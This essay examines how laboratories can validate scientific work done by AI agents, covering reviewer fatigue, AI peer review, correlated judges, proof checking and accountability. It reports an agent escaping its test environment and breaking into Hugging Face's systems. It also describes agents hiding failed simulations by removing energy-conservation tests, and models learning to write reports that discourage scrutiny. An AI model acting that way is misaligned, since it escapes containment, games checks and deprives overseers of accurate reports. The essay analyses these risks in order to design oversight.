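Two people can manage ten hours of review, but it helps only if the decisions that need checking reach them. If 60 of the day's 6,000 decisions are wrong, a random 2 per cent would include about one of them. Even if wrong decisions were ten times as common among the escalated ones as overall, 48 would go unreviewed. Escalating decisions according to their consequences, such as every change to a material property or a convergence tolerance, would be safer than relying on the agent's own uncertainty estimates.

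Real agents can produce this much work cheaply. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave ordinary coding agents broad topics in optimisation and physical science, but no scientific ideas, and told them to keep making progress. The subscriptions cost $800 a month. Within a few weeks the agents had produced enough material for 45 potential papers and eight proposed experimental programmes. The researchers estimated that one person, spending three working days on each, would need more than seven months to review everything. They found no major scientific error in what they had checked, so they couldn't simply dismiss the rest.

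Reading an agent's full record takes time even for a trivial job. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words.

People also stop reading requests when they have to approve too many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of its requests to run a command or take a similar action, but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. This suggests that they think harder about plans, though the high approval rate for actions could be reasonable, since most of them are safe.

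Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected the command, while an automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers caught about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer protecting a year's data. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. Neither point easily explains why testers got worse as the session went on. However, the automatic check screens for actions such as deleting files or leaking secrets, and wouldn't detect a thermal conductivity in the wrong units. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

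Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse over time because "oversight degrades the overseer". In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed of industrial automation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues apply this observation to people who supervise agents.

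They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its models on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the models may learn to write reports that discourage close reading.

This is a position paper with no experiments of its own, and some of the evidence it cites is only loosely related, such as a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. Anthropic's experiment supports the paper's claim that attention fades within a session, but there is less evidence that supervising agents for years erodes a scientist's skill.

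Many of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose would suit a laboratory. An engineer could write down the peak temperature they expect before seeing the agent's figure, as in shadow mode. Engineers could do some studies without the agent to keep in practice. The laboratory could also plant known errors in the reports. If an engineer who usually catches nine out of ten starts catching five, they need a break or different work for a while. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring reviewers like this is a form of surveillance, which managers could misuse to judge performance.

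These remedies make human review more reliable, but most also make it slower. They are practical for ten hours of review a day, but not for 500.

### Can agents do the reviewing?

Human reviewers catch fewer errors than many people assume. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite controlled trials in which reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had planted in a manuscript.

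*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI systems or settings. The best, GPT-5.5, found 71 for about 30 cents a paper. Together the systems found 93. The trials of human reviewers used different papers and errors, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a check this cheap needs to catch only a few errors to be worthwhile.

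GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to find those 71 errors, and Litvak didn't measure how many of the other comments were false alarms. If each comment took five minutes to assess, a person would need about 43 hours to get through the ten papers, which would cost far more than the AI review.

The seven errors that every system missed were all things Litvak had deleted that the paper needed. Failing to notice omissions is a worrying weakness in simulation work, where a missing term may be the only error. A reviewer can read every line of the coffee program without noticing that it leaves out evaporation.

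Luo and colleagues found that AI reviewers also do much better with an agent's logs and code than with the finished paper alone. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites another study in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82 per cent of fabricated papers under the most successful form of deception.

Adding AI reviewers helps less than it seems. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that some AI reviewers of papers from *Nature* journals did about as well as the top-rated human reviewer. But pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21 per cent of their points, compared with 3.1 per cent for pairs of human reviewers. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a panel of nine AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

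A standard formula shows why a larger panel wouldn't solve this. If every pair of n judges has the same correlation ρ between their errors, the panel is worth

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Nine judges are worth two if ρ is about 0.44. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth less than 2.3.

Agents can still find serious faults. In Gusev and Bernal Neira's project, agents first reported certifying bounds for 269 of 289 optimisation problems, with a separate program checking each certificate. Other agents later audited the work and found that this program had accepted invalid steps. The agents repaired it and withdrew the claim, and a new round of work certified 203. None of the original bounds turned out to be false, but the agents' justification for some of them was wrong.

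This result is evidence both for and against relying on agents. Agents found the fault before any person had looked, but it was in a checker that agents had built. Gusev and Bernal Neira didn't review the same material independently, so they can't say whether people would have found the fault.

They propose settling the question by measurement. Experts would check a random sample of the results that agents had accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the audit whenever the models changed. A field could let agents review a type of result once audits showed that they judged it at least as well as people, and return it to human review if the agents got worse. This is a good way to extend agents' autonomy because it uses expert time to test the reviewing process, which covers far more results than the experts could read.

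### Will better agents make validation cheap?

If agents become good enough at reasoning, they should also get better at validating results. DeBardeleben calls this a serious objection in an October 2026 paper that imagines a future with plentiful machine reasoning. But reasoning can't supply everything validation needs. A model can't use a measurement that nobody has made, and only an institution can authorize action on a result.

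One example in the paper is a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. Agents generate 10,000 compositions and use simulations to cut the list to 40. The programme chooses six to make, but the instrument schedule has room for only two, so the laboratory would still get two measurements even if the reasoning were free and instant.

Better agents would make those two measurements more valuable, though, because they could choose the two samples that would settle the most questions, analyse the data more thoroughly and find relevant old measurements in the archives. DeBardeleben's reply therefore shows that validation will always take some resources, but it could still take far fewer than it does today.

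As DeBardeleben accepts, the reply doesn't apply to mathematics and pure computation, because a computer can carry out the decisive test. For example, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement for that case in 56 years. Anyone can check the method by working through the algebra.

Checking can also keep up with very large efforts. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that translating the proof into the language Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts after giving a model about 4,000 open problems. Many of the proofs have Lean versions, but DeBardeleben notes that the others may contain errors.

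In work like this, a laboratory can let agents search with little supervision and accept whatever passes the proof checker, provided someone confirms that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. This still limits autonomy to what the checks can cover, which here is nearly everything.

Some of this could extend to physics. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that researchers have used Lean to write out two theories of how gases stick to surfaces, with every assumption stated. A computer can then check that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. It still takes an experiment to find out whether a real gas on a real surface satisfies those assumptions.

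DeBardeleben's point about authority is weaker than the one about measurement. However well an agent reasons, it can't work out the melting point of an alloy nobody has made if existing data don't determine it. But an institution could let an agent approve its own reactor calculations. There may be good reasons not to, but the restriction is a policy, and it could change as evidence about the agents builds up.

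### What do the checks cost?

Darío Gil made the Genesis Mission's case for speed in February 2026, saying that a hundredfold acceleration of research was coming and that the United States had to move quickly because it was competing with China, according to Broadband Breakfast. He expects doubters to change their minds once AI has advanced fields such as fusion and quantum computing.

If a better alloy would save reactor operators $10 million a year, delaying it six months for extra checking costs them $5 million. Human research is also imperfect. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite replication projects that reproduced only 36 per cent of the results they tested in psychology and 61 per cent in experimental economics. Holding agents to a standard that people don't meet would be unreasonable, especially if the agents are faster.

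Faster reasoning speeds up only part of a project. Suppose a study takes a year, with nine months of planning, coding and analysis and three months of measurements. Making the first part a hundred times faster cuts it to under three days, but the whole study still takes a little over three months, so it is only about four times faster. To speed up the whole study nearly a hundredfold, the laboratory would have to skip the measurements or make them much faster.

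That is a real loss compared with what Gil promises. It is worth accepting for a result that is about to be used in a reactor, though perhaps not in exploratory work.

Checks also reject correct results. Suppose agents produce 1,000 results, of which 50 are wrong. A check that catches 90 per cent of the wrong results and rejects 5 per cent of the correct ones will stop 45 errors and about 48 correct results, so more than half of what it rejects is correct. In routine work someone can repeat those runs, but a surprising discovery may be lost if nobody looks at it again. A laboratory should therefore keep what it rejects, with the reasons, and regularly have someone recheck a sample by a different method.

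Separating exploration from acceptance can also avoid much of the delay. DeBardeleben suggests letting agents run low-risk experiments on their own and having a separate review decide which results count as evidence. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* illustrates the same distinction with the chemist Kekulé, who said that the structure of benzene came to him in a dream. Other chemists only had to check the structure he proposed.

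Gusev and Bernal Neira would go further and publish unreviewed results, so that others can check them or build on them. Each claim would carry a label showing whether a machine had checked it, agents had reviewed it, experts had audited it by sampling, or a person had reviewed it. Good work would then not have to wait months for review. But the label could get lost when someone copies the result, as happened with A-Lab, whose compounds were still described as "novel" in a one-line summary after the correction. Software that blocks unreviewed numbers from entering a design calculation would be safer than a label alone.

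### Who answers for the result?

Even an agent that rarely made mistakes couldn't take responsibility for them. DeBardeleben (2026) points out in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that people who misuse authority can lose their jobs or reputations, and that knowing this beforehand affects what they do. An agent can hold the same authority, such as permission to submit jobs, but has no career to lose. Its operators can retrain it or switch it off, but the consequences of a bad decision fall on people and institutions.

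An agent that has to rescue a failed simulation could loosen a tolerance, add artificial damping or remove the test that shows energy isn't being conserved. Each change might make the run finish while hiding evidence that something is wrong with the physics. A scientist who knowingly did this would risk their position.

One answer is that laboratories and companies are already liable for the equipment they use, and that nobody expects an autopilot to be accountable. DeBardeleben largely agrees, but notes that liability usually takes effect after the damage is done. Liability protects the simulation only if it leads the laboratory to set up controls beforehand. The main proposed control is that the process that suggests an action should not be the only one that approves and audits it. DeBardeleben also accepts that most of these controls are ordinary good practice in running a supercomputer.

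An incident in July 2026 shows why the controls around an agent matter. During an OpenAI security test, an AI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agent. Nobody had directed each step, but OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced attacks, weakened its tendency to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben argues that saying the model "went rogue" misplaces the responsibility.

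The argument supports naming a responsible person more strongly than it supports limiting autonomy. Laboratories rely on thermometers and simulation codes, which can't be punished, because people have tested them. If audits showed that an agent hid failed simulations less often than scientists do, its lack of a career would hardly matter for reliability. Gusev and Bernal Neira similarly argue that a reviewer's measured record is a firmer basis for trust than a reputation. But someone would still have to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and explain that decision if the casing melted.

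Current laboratory practice assigns part of this responsibility. DOE's quality order makes the contractor responsible for meeting its requirements whoever does the work, and NERSC makes users responsible for everything their agents do on its machines. Osprey's operators approve changes to an accelerator. None of these practices determines which scientist vouches for the claim that the casing stays 80 degrees below its limit. DeBardeleben's October paper recommends a named institutional owner for every consequential action, even if nobody chose the individual steps, and the same rule would make sense for consequential results.

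Naming a person to review the work is not enough if that person can't do the job. Gusev and Bernal Neira warn that a signature looks the same whether or not anyone has read the work. Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. They recommend making people responsible for oversight only if they also have the time, training and authority to do it. Mitchell and colleagues add that the reviewer shouldn't benefit when the work is approved.

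The engineer in charge of the reactor studies would then have a limit on how many studies they sign, in addition to the limits on the agent. If the agent finishes 40 studies a week and the engineer can properly check four, the engineer should sign only those four. They could sign more if tested automatic checks covered most of the work, but until then the other 36 should not be used in the design.
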